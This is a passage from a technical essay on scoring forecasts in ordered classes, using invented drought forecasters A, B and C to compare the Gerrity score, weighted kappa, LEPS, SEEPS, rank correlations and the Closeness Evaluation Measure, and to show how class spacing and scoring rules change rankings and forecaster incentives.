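| Moderate / severe | 1 | 1 | 39% | 33% |
| Severe / extreme | 1 | 0.444 | 17% | 33% |
| Linear kappa | 0.81 | 0.91 | | |
| Gerrity score | 0.86 | 0.81 | | |

The Peirce scores equal the threshold kappas that make up linear kappa, as they always do when the forecast and observed frequencies match. There are then as many misses as false alarms at each threshold, and if each makes up a share $m$ of the cases, both measures reduce to $1 - m/[e_k(1-e_k)]$. For each of A and B, linear kappa and the Gerrity score therefore average the same three numbers.

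Linear kappa and the Gerrity score rank A and B differently only because linear kappa gives little weight to the threshold for extreme drought, while the Gerrity score weights all thresholds equally. With the official drought frequencies, the threshold for exceptional drought would have 25% of the weight in the Gerrity score and about 6% in linear kappa.

Equal weights also penalize a lack of detail. The forecaster who says only "drought" or "no drought" is always right, but if "drought" counts as a forecast of moderate drought, the three Peirce scores are 1, 0 and 0, so the Gerrity score is 0.33. The same forecasts had a gamma of 1 and a Somers' D of 0.69.

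A wrong forecast can earn more than a correct one. In the example, confusing severe with extreme drought earns 0.67, because the forecast is still on the correct side of the threshold for severe drought. A correct forecast of moderate drought earns only 0.40, while a correct forecast of extreme drought earns 4.00. These rewards make sense only as parts of an average, and would be poor feedback on a single forecast.

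Kubo and colleagues applied the score to forecasts from Japan's space weather centre, which predicts the class of each day's largest solar flare on a four-class scale. They examined 5,844 days from 2000 to 2015. Flares in the top class occurred on 130 days, or about 2%, which is also the official frequency of exceptional drought. The forecasters correctly predicted the top class on 29 of those 130 days.

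The Peirce score was 0.505 at the middle threshold and 0.213 at the top one. The Gerrity score was 0.477, which implies a Peirce score of about 0.71 at the lowest threshold. Linear kappa would have given the middle threshold more than eight times the weight of the top one, so it would barely have reflected the forecasters' weakness on the largest flares. Even with 16 years of data, the forecasters' Gerrity score may not have differed significantly from the score for assuming that each day would repeat the last.

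### LEPS and the percentile scale

Another group of scores measures errors on the scale of climatological probability. M. Neil Ward and Chris Folland introduced the linear error in probability space, or LEPS, in 1991 for seasonal rainfall. *A new equitable score suitable for verifying precipitation in numerical weather prediction* (Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues, 2010) gives an example from Balmoral in Belgium. In October, 73% of days there have 2.5 mm of rain or less, and 82% have 5.0 mm or less, so a forecast of 2.5 mm on a day with 5.0 mm is wrong by 0.09.

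This suits drought well, because the Drought Monitor defines its classes by percentiles. The original LEPS was not equitable, so J. M. Potts and colleagues revised it in 1996. If $u$ and $v$ are the climatological probabilities of values no higher than the forecast and the observation, the revised score is

$$3\left(1 - |u-v| + u^2 - u + v^2 - v\right) - 1.$$

A correct forecast scores 0.50 at the median and 1.72 at the 5th percentile. Forecasting the 10th percentile when the 5th occurs scores 1.44, which is 0.28 less than a correct forecast. Forecasting the 5th when the 10th occurs also scores 1.44, but a correct forecast would have scored 1.46, so the loss is only 0.02. An error of the same size near the median would lose between 0.14 and 0.16.

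For forecasts in classes, Potts and colleagues averaged this reward over all values within the forecast and observed classes. They published matrices only for three and five equally common classes, which discouraged wider use. Taggart and Loveday have since derived the general formula and proved that the class version is equitable.

The LEPS formula, rescaled so that a perfect forecaster gets 1, gives A 0.80 and B 0.96 in the invented example. LEPS ranks B first, whereas the Gerrity score ranks A first. Both scores are equitable, but equitability only fixes the score of forecasters with no skill and doesn't determine how to rank the others.

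### Barnston's revision and SEEPS

Barnston revised the Heidke score, also in 1992, because the ordinary version treats all wrong classes alike. He began with penalties proportional to the class difference, then adjusted them until every constant forecast scored zero on average, which made the matrix asymmetric. His score assumes equally common classes, such as the three that seasonal forecasters use, so it doesn't apply to A and B.

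Daily rainfall can't be split into equally common classes if "dry" is to be one of them, because many places are dry on most days. Rodwell and colleagues, who work at ECMWF, designed the Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space (SEEPS) for this case. It has three classes: dry, meaning no more than 0.2 mm in a day, light rain and heavy rain. The boundary between light and heavy depends on the place and month, and light rain is always twice as common as heavy. With frequencies $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ for dry, light and heavy, the scoring matrix is

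$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \dfrac{1}{1-q_1} & \dfrac{1}{q_3}+\dfrac{1}{1-q_1}\\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{q_1} & 0 & \dfrac{1}{q_3}\\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{q_1}+\dfrac{1}{1-q_3} & \dfrac{1}{1-q_3} & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Rows are forecasts and columns are observations, both in the order dry, light, heavy. The entries are penalties. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and always forecasting the same category gives an average of 1. The penalty for forecasting a dry day when heavy rain falls is 4.00 where half the days are dry and 13.33 where 85% are dry. The penalty for forecasting heavy rain on a dry day is 1.60 in the first climate and 1.11 in the second.

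The penalties become extreme in very dry or very wet climates, so Rodwell and colleagues use only places where between 10% and 85% of days are dry. In August this excludes southern Spain, Turkey and North Africa.

Rodwell and colleagues used SEEPS to track ECMWF's rainfall forecasts outside the tropics from 1995 to 2008. Forecasts in 2008 were about as good as forecasts made two days closer to the event in 1995. A fixed version of the model, run on the same years, barely improved, although the volume of observations fed into it grew a hundredfold. They therefore attribute the improvement to better models and better use of the data. Developers now use SEEPS to test machine-learning weather models too.

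### Which scores are equivalent

Taggart and Loveday, of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, have shown that most of these scores belong to one family. They call two scores equivalent if multiplying one by a constant and adding an amount that depends only on the observation gives the other. Forecasters cannot control the observation, so equivalent scores always rank two forecasters of the same cases the same way.

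Scores in this family penalize a forecast for each threshold it is on the wrong side of. At threshold $k$, the penalty is $w_k(1-e_k)$ for a miss and $w_k e_k$ for a false alarm, where the weight $w_k$ can be chosen freely. Every choice of weights gives an equitable score. After rescaling so that constant forecasts get 0 and perfect forecasts get 1, each score is a weighted average of the Peirce scores at the individual thresholds, with weight $w_k e_k(1-e_k)$ on threshold $k$.

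| Score | Classes | Weight of each threshold's Peirce score |
|---|---|---|
| Peirce | two | there is only one threshold |
| Gerrity | any number | equal |
| SEEPS | three | equal |
| Barnston's revised Heidke | any number, equally common | proportional to $e_k(1-e_k)$ |
| LEPS, class version | any number | no weights reproduce it |

SEEPS is therefore equivalent to the Gerrity score for three classes. The SEEPS penalty is the Gerrity reward for a correct forecast minus the reward for the forecast made. Barnston's score uses the same weights as linear kappa does for unbiased forecasts, so the two measures agree for those forecasts. With three equally common classes, both thresholds have the same weight, and Barnston's score is also equivalent to Gerrity's. With five equally common classes, Barnston's weights for the four thresholds are 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%.

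The revised LEPS for continuous values also belongs to the family, but its class version does not. With three equally common classes, the penalty (in units of one ninth) is 3 for forecasting the lowest class when the middle one occurs, and 9 for forecasting the middle class when the highest occurs. If penalties added up across thresholds, the penalty for forecasting the lowest class when the highest occurs would be 12, but it is 15. Taggart and Loveday found that two of Gandin and Murphy's own matrices are also outside the family.

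### The case for equitability

Hogan and colleagues argue that an inequitable score can rank guessing above skill. Suppose two people predict an event at random, one 10% of the time and the other 90% of the time, and the second scores higher. A forecaster who predicts the event 10% of the time with a little skill will beat the first guesser but may still lose to the second. That forecaster could then score higher by abandoning skill and predicting the event at random more often. Essentially the same thing happened when always forecasting "no tornado" gave a larger share of correct forecasts than Finley achieved.

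A common zero also helps when combining results from different climates. An average of SEEPS over Europe has a clear meaning because constant forecasts have the same expected score in Ireland as in Greece. Otherwise, differences between regions would partly reflect how well a forecaster could score in each one by always predicting the most common class.

Livezey (2004), in *The Gerrity equitable skill score as a near optimal alternative*, urged the U.S. Climate Prediction Center to replace its version of the Heidke score with Gerrity's. He objected that forecasters could manipulate the Heidke score and that it didn't account for the size of errors or the difficulty of forecasts. The centre wanted to keep a score its users knew. Livezey replied that the centre could recalculate the whole record from its digital archive, that its professional partners would easily understand the new score,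 and that most of its customers didn't understand the old one anyway.

The argument about guessing is strong, but it doesn't show that all constant forecasts deserve the same score. Forecasting "exceptional drought" every week in a place where it never occurs would do more harm than always forecasting "moderate drought". Taggart and Loveday therefore object to the usual claim that equitable scores treat all "unskillful" forecasts alike. Constant forecasts all lack discrimination, the ability to distinguish one case from another, but some are closer to the truth than others. Taggart and Loveday suggest that the best constant forecast for the purpose may be a better baseline.

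The case is also weaker for forecasts given as probabilities. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that no smooth score of the usual additive kind is both equitable and proper. Under a proper score, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probabilities they believe. Jolliffe and Stephenson consider propriety more important for probability forecasts, but still consider equitability highly relevant to forecasts that name a class.

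Taggart and Loveday found scores with both properties by allowing sudden jumps, but these scores use little of what the forecaster reports. Their two-class score depends only on whether the stated probability is above or below the climatological one. Where drought occurs 20% of the time, forecasts of 25% and 90% would get the same score.

### Rare and unobserved classes

The Gerrity score divides by the frequency of each event, so it cannot be computed when an event never happens. Exceptional drought does not occur in the invented example, but Forecast C predicts it 10 times. C's Peirce scores at the first three thresholds are 0, 0.571 and 0.778, but its score at the fourth is undefined because the hit rate is zero divided by zero.

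There are several ways around this, and they give different scores. Merging exceptional with extreme drought removes the fourth threshold and gives C a score of 0.45. Keeping the threshold and assuming a tiny long-run frequency for exceptional drought gives 0.31 with Gerrity's rewards. With the equivalent penalties, which are zero for a correct forecast, subtracting the average penalty from 1 gives 0.56.

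This will happen often with real droughts. Rodwell and colleagues calculate that an event with a probability of 5% has a 21% chance of not appearing in 30 independent cases. For exceptional drought, which has a probability of 2%, the chance is 55%. If exceptional drought occurs exactly once, that case alone determines the hit rate at the top threshold, which has a quarter of the weight in a five-class Gerrity score. A forecaster who called that drought "extreme" instead of "exceptional" would score about 0.25 lower.

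Taking the frequencies from a long climate record prevents division by zero. But with Gerrity's rewards, even a perfect forecaster's score then depends on how often each category happens to occur in the cases scored. At the threshold for exceptional drought, the score would be 0.02 if 100 cases included no exceptional droughts, 1.00 if they included two, and 1.98 if they included four.

SEEPS avoids this problem because a correct forecast always has a penalty of zero. Rodwell and colleagues found that SEEPS varies less from sample to sample than the Gerrity score when expected skill is above 0.5, and more when it is below. When two forecasters predict the same cases, the extra noise in the Gerrity score cancels out of the difference between their scores.

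Outdated frequencies can also give a constant forecast too high a score, as they can in a Heidke score with a fixed baseline. If the record puts drought at 20% but it now occurs 40% of the time, always forecasting drought averages 1.00 under Peirce's rewards, the score meant for a perfect forecaster. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2022), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, note that a score with rewards from a past period is no longer truly equitable. Using frequencies from the sample itself keeps the score equitable, but then forecasters don't know how much an error will lower their score until the period is over.

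### The relative cost of misses and false alarms

Taggart and colleagues also object that Gandin-Murphy scores penalize misses and false alarms equally, although one usually harms users more than the other. The scoring matrix is symmetric, so in the example the Gerrity reward for confusing severe with extreme drought is 0.67 whichever of the two was forecast.

The later paper by Taggart and Loveday shows that this symmetry is misleading, because the rewards for correct forecasts differ. Forecasting "severe" when the drought is extreme scores 0.67 instead of 4.00, a loss of 3.33, while forecasting "extreme" when it is severe scores 0.67 instead of 1.04, a loss of 0.37. The actual penalties at each threshold are as follows.

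| Threshold | Frequency of the event | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate drought or worse | 60% | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Severe drought or worse | 30% | 1.11 | 0.48 |
| Extreme drought | 10% | 3.33 | 0.37 |

The penalty for a miss is $(1-e_k)/e_k$ times the penalty for a false alarm. This ratio also determines how readily a forecaster should name a severe class to get the best score. It is 9 for extreme drought in the example and would be 49 for exceptional drought at its official frequency. The objection therefore holds in a different form, because the climate determines the unequal penalties and the users of the forecast do not. If a water manager considers a missed drought three times as serious as a false alarm, the penalties match that judgment only at a threshold that drought passes a quarter of the time.

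## How the assumed distance between classes changes the result

B beats A under linear kappa and loses to A under the Gerrity score, and renumbering the classes was enough to reverse their order under quadratic kappa. Results like these have led some researchers to reject any measure that puts numbers on ordered classes. Their argument usually has four steps:

1. Class labels carry only order.
2. Pearson correlation and quadratic kappa use the differences between labels.
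3. Their values therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.
4. A measure that uses only order is therefore better.

In *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification*, Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues (2020) consider software that sorts text into ordered classes, such as negative, neutral and positive reviews. Citing Stevens, they argue that assuming intervals between classes violates the ordinal scale, and that a measure should keep the same value under any renumbering of the classes that preserves their order. Mean absolute error, Pearson correlation and weighted kappa can change under such a renumbering, while unweighted kappa, Spearman correlation and Kendall's tau-b do not.

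The numbers assigned to the classes affect the result, but the choice of numbers is not arbitrary, and measures that use only the order of the classes do not avoid that choice.

### Three distances between the same drought classes

The words "severe" and "extreme" show only which drought is worse. The U.S. Drought Monitor also gives its classes numerical limits, but there are several ways to calculate distances from them. The table below gives the distance from the start of each drought class to the start of the next.

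| Scale | Where D1, D2, D3 and D4 begin | D1 to D2 | D2 to D3 | D3 to D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 20, 10, 5, 2 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Standardized Precipitation Index | -0.8, -1.3, -1.6, -2.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Return period in years | 5, 10, 20, 50 | 5 | 10 | 30 |

All three scales describe how rare the dryness is. As drought gets worse, the steps between classes shrink on the percentile scale, grow on the return-period scale and stay roughly even on the index. The steps are also nearly equal on a logarithmic return-period scale, because the return period grows by factors of 2, 2 and 2.5. Equal steps are therefore one defensible choice for the drought classes.

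Ignoring known distances between classes can hide differences between classifiers. *Adapting performance metrics for ordinal classification to interval scale* (Binotto and Delgado, 2025) compares two invented classifiers that sort 100 people into short, average and tall. Both are right 90 times and never miss by more than one class, so they score the same if the classes are treated as equally spaced. But if "short" covers 5 cm, "average" 10 cm and "tall" 15 cm, the classifier that only confuses short with average people can be wrong by at most 15 cm, while the other, which sometimes calls average people tall, can be wrong by 25 cm.

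Binotto and Delgado also discuss classes with no outer limit, such as the oldest group in a study of age prediction. The study ended that group at 100 years, an arbitrary limit that did no harm only because the results were scored in equal steps. Exceptional drought has the same problem. It ends at zero on the percentile scale but has no outer limit on the index or in return periods, so its position on those two scales is a matter of judgement.

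### The power of the penalties

Correlation and quadratic kappa do use the differences between class numbers, as the argument says, but this involves two separate choices. If class $i$ has the number $z_i$, a general form of the disagreement weight is

$$w_{ij} = |z_i - z_j|^p.$$

The numbers $z$ set how far apart neighbouring classes are, and the power $p$ sets how steeply the penalty rises with distance. Linear and quadratic kappa both space the classes equally and differ only in the power, which is 1 for linear and 2 for quadratic.

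Van Oest (2022), in *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter*, studies the power while keeping the steps equal. Let $O_d$ be the share of cases in which the forecast misses by $d$ classes, and $E_d$ the share expected by chance. Weighted kappa is then

$$\kappa_p = 1 - \frac{\sum_d d^p\, O_d}{\sum_d d^p\, E_d}.$$

For A and B, chance alone would produce a miss of one class in 40% of cases, two classes in 22% and three classes in 8%. Both forecasters miss by only one class, so raising the power increases the penalty expected by chance but not their observed penalty, and their scores rise.

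The last column of the next table adds a forecaster who is right 92 times out of 100. In the other 8 cases, the forecaster predicts extreme drought when there is no drought 4 times, and no drought when there is extreme drought 4 times.

| Power | A | B | Eight errors of three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unweighted) | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 1 (linear) | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
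| 2 (quadratic) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The new forecaster ranks first without weights and last with linear or quadratic weights. The power applied to the distance matters here because the forecasters miss by different distances. It cannot change the order of A and B, because A always loses twice as much as B when the steps between classes are equal.

In practice, kappa usually rises with the power. Van Oest reports that Warrens found quadratic kappa to be higher than linear kappa in 19 of 20 published tables. In van Oest's collection of 31 data sets, increasing the power from 1 (linear weights) raised kappa in 27. Kappa rises with the power when large misses are rarer, relative to chance, than small ones. The forecaster with eight large errors is an exception, because that forecaster makes three-class misses as often as expected by chance and makes no smaller misses.

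The effect is often large. In 17 of the 31 data sets, the score changed by at least 0.10 per unit of power. In an example from Tran, Dolgun and Demirhan (2021), *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures*, two radiologists sorted 85 breast films into four classes from normal to cancer. Kappa is 0.47 without weights, 0.52 with a power of 0.5, 0.57 with linear weights and 0.67 with quadratic weights.

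Van Oest points out that researchers could choose a higher power just to report better agreement, and that most studies use quadratic weights with little or no justification. This risk is greatest when a score has to pass a fixed standard. When forecasters predict the same cases, a higher power may raise all their scores without changing how the forecasters rank.

### The number of classes

*Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories* (Brenner and Kliebsch, 1996) found that quadratic kappa tends to increase with the number of classes under a wide range of conditions, while linear kappa seems less sensitive to that number.

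In an idealized case, forecast and observation are jointly normal and unbiased, with the same spread and a correlation of 0.80. If the median divides both into two classes, linear and quadratic kappa are both 0.59. With more and more classes of equal width, quadratic kappa rises toward the correlation of 0.80, while linear kappa falls toward $1-\sqrt{1-0.80}$, or 0.55. Quadratic kappa therefore rises by 0.21 without any improvement in the forecasts.

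Merging two classes sets the distance between them to zero. If severe and extreme drought become one class, B's forecasts are perfect. A never confused those two classes, but its quadratic kappa still drops from 0.90 to 0.86 because random forecasts are no longer penalized for confusing them.

Merging classes can also change which forecaster ranks first. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* grouped scores from 1 to 5 into three classes before comparing three AI models with a surgical consensus. When the classes were 1–2, 3 and 4–5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a linear kappa of 0.19 and Gemini 3 Pro had 0.15. When the classes were 1–3, 4 and 5, Claude had 0.45 and Gemini had 0.50. The study concluded that its data did not support ranking the models by agreement on classes.

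### The spacing at which A overtakes B

For A and B, the spacing decides the ranking. Both have the same totals as the observations, so with squared distances their quadratic kappa equals their correlation, and each loses its mean squared error divided by twice the variance of the observed class numbers. Call the gap between no drought and moderate drought $g_1$, and the gap between severe and extreme drought $g_3$. A's mean squared error is $0.20\,g_1^2$ and B's is $0.10\,g_3^2$. A therefore wins when

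$$0.10\,g_3^2 > 0.20\,g_1^2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{g_3}{g_1} > \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41.$$

The gap between moderate and severe drought affects both scores but not their order.

The table below applies five spacings. The percentile row uses the midpoints of the official ranges, and 60 for the whole range from 20 to 100, which the example treats as no drought. The next two rows convert those midpoints into values of a standard normal index and into return periods. The last row represents a user for whom extreme drought is much more costly than severe drought. C also needs a number for exceptional drought, which is 4, 1, -2.33, 100 and 10, from the first row to the last.

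| Spacing | Numbers for classes 0 to 3 | $g_3/g_1$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Percentile midpoints | 60, 15, 7.5, 3.5 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.999 | 0.23 |
| Standardized index | 0.25, -1.04, -1.44, -1.81 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Return period in years | 1.7, 6.7, 13.3, 28.6 | 3.0 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Cost-like scores | 0, 1, 2, 5 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

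On the percentile scale, B scores almost perfectly because its errors cross a gap of only 4 points, while A's cross a gap of 45. On the return-period scale, A scores higher because its errors cross a gap of 5 years, while B's cross a gap of 15. With the other classes at their midpoints, the ranking on each scale stays the same wherever the very wide "no drought" class is placed within its range.

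C ranks last under all five spacings, so its bias is a serious fault on any of these scales. Its Pearson correlation is perfect under equal spacing and stays between 0.94 and 0.99 under the four unequal spacings.

A overtakes B when $g_3/g_1$ exceeds $2^{1/p}$, where $p$ is the power used in the penalty. This threshold is 2 for linear penalties and 1.41 for quadratic ones. If the classes are numbered 0, 1, 2 and 4, the ratio is 2, so A and B tie at 0.84 with linear penalties and A wins with quadratic ones.

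A makes twice as many errors as B, so A scores better when confusing severe with extreme drought is treated as more than twice as serious as confusing no drought with moderate drought. This holds for every power and every spacing. A water manager could probably say whether the first error is that much more serious without knowing anything about kappa.

Some users, such as an agency whose main decision is whether to declare a drought, would instead put the largest gap between no drought and the mildest drought class. Warrens (2013), in *Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables*, distinguishes scales that run from low to high from scales that begin with an absence, such as no disability, moderate disability and severe disability. For the second kind, Cicchetti proposed a penalty of 2 for confusing absence with moderate presence, 1 for confusing moderate with severe presence and 3 for confusing absence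 with severe presence. Drought classes fit this pattern, since the lowest class means no drought. Numbering them 0, 2, 3 and 4 this way, with linear penalties, lowers A's score from 0.81 to 0.74 and raises B's from 0.91 to 0.94.

The distances assigned between classes are arbitrary only if nobody specifies what the forecasts are for. Some conclusions hold for any spacing. For example, a forecaster who made all of forecaster A's errors plus others, with the same totals for each class, would score below A.

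### Every measure on the same forecasts

Measures that look very different can also be compared by the relative loss they assign to errors. The last column below gives the average loss from one of B's errors divided by the average loss from one of A's. A ranks above B only if this ratio is more than 2.

| Measure | A | B | C | Relative cost of one of B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 80% | 90% | 0% | 1 |
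| Skill against the climatological mean | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Unweighted kappa (Heidke score) | 0.71 | 0.86 | -0.25 | 1 |
| Linear kappa | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.84 | 0.985 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Gamma | 0.93 | 0.985 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Somers' D | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.43 |
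| Generalized discrimination score | 90% | 98% | 100% | 0.43 |
| Polychoric correlation | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1 | under 2 |
| LEPS, class version | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Gerrity score | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.31 to 0.56 | 2.7 |
| Closeness Evaluation Measure | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 1.04 |

The LEPS figure for C is calculated with exceptional drought at the very end of the percentile scale, because that category never occurred. The Gerrity score is given as a range because there are different ways of handling a category that never occurred. Amigó and colleagues propose the Closeness Evaluation Measure, shown in the last row.

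Only the Gerrity score ranks A above B, but a majority of measures favoring B doesn't show that B is the better forecaster, because many of them share the same assumptions. Six give A's and B's errors equal weight, so B scores better because it makes fewer. Another six give B's errors less than half the weight of A's.

### Order-only measures and class frequencies

Spearman correlation, gamma, tau-b and Somers' D don't change when the classes are renumbered, but they still have a spacing between classes built in, contrary to what the case for order-only measures assumes. The last column of the table shows that they count one of B's errors as between 0.18 and 0.44 times as serious as one of A's. Those figures come from how often each class occurs.

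In the example, 1,200 of the 3,500 pairs that Somers' D counts compare no drought with moderate drought, and only 200 compare severe with extreme drought. A forecaster who separated every other pair of classes correctly but could not tell severe from extreme drought would still score 0.94.

With the official drought frequencies, 100 cases give 1,731 pairs in which the two cases belong to different classes. Of these, 1,600 compare a drought with no drought, and only 6 compare extreme with exceptional drought. A forecaster who could never tell those two classes apart, but was otherwise perfect, would have a Somers' D of 0.997.

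Amigó and colleagues accept that distances must come from somewhere, and take them from the class frequencies on purpose. They also want a measure to reward any forecast that moves closer to the correct class, which rank correlations don't do, as Forecast C shows. In their measure, the closeness of forecast class $i$ to observed class $j$ is

$$\text{prox}(i,j) = -\log_2 \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}n_i + n_{i+1} + \dots + n_j}{N},$$

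where $n_i$ is the number of observations in class $i$ and the sum runs from the forecast class to the observed one, in either direction. The score is the total closeness divided by the total for perfect forecasts. Two classes are close if few cases lie between them, and a correct forecast of a rare class earns more than a correct forecast of a common one.

When severe drought is forecast and extreme drought occurs, the fraction is (10 + 10)/100, so the closeness is 2.32. A correct forecast of extreme drought has a closeness of 4.32. When closeness is summed over all cases, one of B's errors lowers the score slightly more than one of A's. Under Spearman correlation, one of B's errors lowers the score less than a fifth as much as one of A's. Both measures ignore the class numbers and derive their distances from the same frequencies, but in different ways, so the order of the classes doesn't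 by itself determine how serious an error is.

The Closeness Evaluation Measure also has no fixed score for forecasters without skill. In the example, a forecaster who always predicts moderate drought scores 0.56, higher than C's 0.52.

Amigó and colleagues defend frequency-based distances with an example from peer review. If most reviewers are undecided and few accept or reject a paper outright, "weak accept" and "weak reject" are close to the ends of the scale in practice, so the disagreement between them is serious. If most reviewers take a clear stance, the same two verdicts are close together. This makes sense for reviewers, who choose how to use the scale. It is less convincing for drought, because the weather determines how often each class occurs, and a wet decade doesn't make the difference between severe and extreme drought less important to a farmer.

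A better defence of basing the distances on class frequencies is that nobody can choose the frequencies to favour a particular forecaster. With assigned class numbers, anyone who prefers forecaster A can find a spacing under which A wins. Preventing this matters when a weather service scores its own forecasts. But the service can get the same protection by announcing a spacing before the forecasts come in, and that spacing stays the same when the climate changes.

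A reader may not be able to tell from a measure's name which spacing it uses. In his 2014 paper on weighted kappa, Warrens suggests that researchers could use Spearman correlation for ordered classes instead of weighted kappa. The version he describes applies Pearson's formula to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, so it assumes equal steps between classes rather than the unequal steps between average ranks.

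### Choosing and reporting a spacing

No single score is neutral, so whoever publishes one should state the spacing it assumes and give a reason for it. Mesa-Eguiagaray, Böhning and colleagues (2016), in *Inter-rater reliability of the QuIS as an assessment of the quality*, did this for a scale that rates how hospital staff treat patients. The scale has two positive classes, one neutral class and two negative classes. Standard weights penalize every disagreement between neighbouring classes equally. The clinicians on the team judged confusing the two positive classes less serious than confusing a positive class with the neutral one, so they gave the first 75% of the credit for a match and the second 50%. They gave no credit for confusing positive with negative, which they considered a complete disagreement.

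The team then compared 15 sets of weights on 354 interactions that pairs of observers had rated. Kappa ranged from 0.53 to 0.62, and their preferred weights gave 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.68. The choice of weights therefore mattered less than sampling uncertainty. They still advise researchers to fix the weights in advance rather than try several sets and keep the one that gives the highest kappa.

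Reporting several results is different from choosing one after seeing them. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* recommends giving both linear and quadratic kappa when some disagreements matter more than others. This shows the effect of changing the power applied to the distance between classes, but not the effect of changing the spacing of the classes. Both versions rank B above A, so a reader who saw only these two results would not learn that the order reverses if extreme drought is placed far enough from severe drought.

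Evaluations of drought forecasts would be more informative if they reported a score for the spacing that suits the main use, along with scores for one spacing that narrows towards the severe end, such as percentiles, and one that widens, such as return periods. Both come from the official definitions. If the ranking of the forecasts changes with the spacing, the report can also give the point where it changes. For example, B is better than A unless confusing severe with extreme drought is more than twice as serious as confusing no drought with moderate drought.

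Van Oest suggests publishing two further numbers with kappa that describe how it changes with the power, so that readers can estimate the score for other powers without the original data. Across the 31 data sets, the estimates differed from the true values by 0.002 on average. The method turns A's linear kappa of 0.81 into estimates of 0.71 for unweighted kappa and 0.90 for quadratic kappa, both correct to two decimals. But it assumes equal steps between classes, so it can't estimate kappa for unequal spacing. For that, readers need the full contingency table, which has only 25 numbers for five drought classes.

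## What each score rewards a forecaster for saying

Forecasters rarely know which class will occur, but they must choose one of several possible classes to forecast. The class that earns the best score depends on the measure, so the choice of measure gives forecasters an incentive to favor some classes over others, whether or not anyone intended it.

Suppose a forecaster gives classes 0 to 3 probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, in a county where they normally occur 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. Severe drought (class 2) is both the most likely class and the median, since the chances of a milder class (0.4) and a worse one (0.2) are each below one half. The table shows the expected score for naming each class. The last column uses the penalty form of the Gerrity score, which gives a correct forecast a penalty of zero.

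| Class named | Chance of an exact match | Mean difference in classes | Mean squared difference | Mean Gerrity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no drought) | 10% | 1.7 | 3.7 | 1.83 |
| 1 (moderate) | 30% | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.42 |
| 2 (severe) | 40% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| 3 (extreme) | 20% | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.57 |

Severe drought is the best forecast in the first three columns. Under the Gerrity score, the best forecast is extreme drought, even though the forecaster thinks it has an 80% chance of being wrong.

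### Directives, consistent scores and proper scores

A directive is a stated rule for turning probabilities into one class, such as "name the most likely class" or "name the class that contains the median". The two rules agree here but can differ. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 for classes 0 to 3, the most likely class is 0 and the median is in class 1.

A score is consistent with a directive if forecasters get the best expected score by following it. The share of exact matches is consistent with naming the most likely class, and the mean number of classes between forecast and outcome is consistent with naming the median. If an agency asks for the median but ranks its forecasters by the Gerrity score, those who follow the directive can rank below those who name whichever class gives them the best expected score.

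For scores that add up penalties across thresholds, the best choice depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose a miss at some threshold costs $M$, a false alarm costs $F$, and the forecaster believes that drought will pass the threshold with probability $\pi$. Naming a class below the threshold has an expected cost of $\pi M$, and naming one above it has an expected cost of $(1-\pi)F$. The higher class is better when

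$$\pi > \frac{F}{M+F}.$$

The mean difference in classes penalizes both errors equally, so the required probability is one half. The next table compares this probability with those for the Gerrity score and for a user for whom a miss is three times as serious as a false alarm.

| Threshold | Forecaster's probability of passing it | Required: equal costs | Required: Gerrity score | Required: misses three times as costly |
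|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate drought or worse | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Severe drought or worse | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Extreme drought | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The forecaster's probabilities exceed all three Gerrity requirements, but only the lower two requirements in each of the other columns. Even the user who considers misses three times as serious would want a forecast of "severe".

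Forecasters who publish their probabilities don't need a directive, but their score should still be proper, meaning that they do best on average by reporting the probabilities they believe. A proper score is strictly proper if every other report does worse on average.

Improper scores can look reasonable. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology issues seasonal forecasts as probabilities for three equally common classes. Taggart and Loveday describe a 2005 method for scoring them that averages the LEPS rewards for the three classes, weighted by the stated probabilities. If a forecaster believes the probabilities are 0.05, 0.65 and 0.30, from the bottom class to the top, reporting them earns 0.10 on average. Claiming to be certain of the top class earns 0.16, the highest average reward possible, even though the forecaster thinks the middle class is most likely.

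### The Gerrity score and the crossing point

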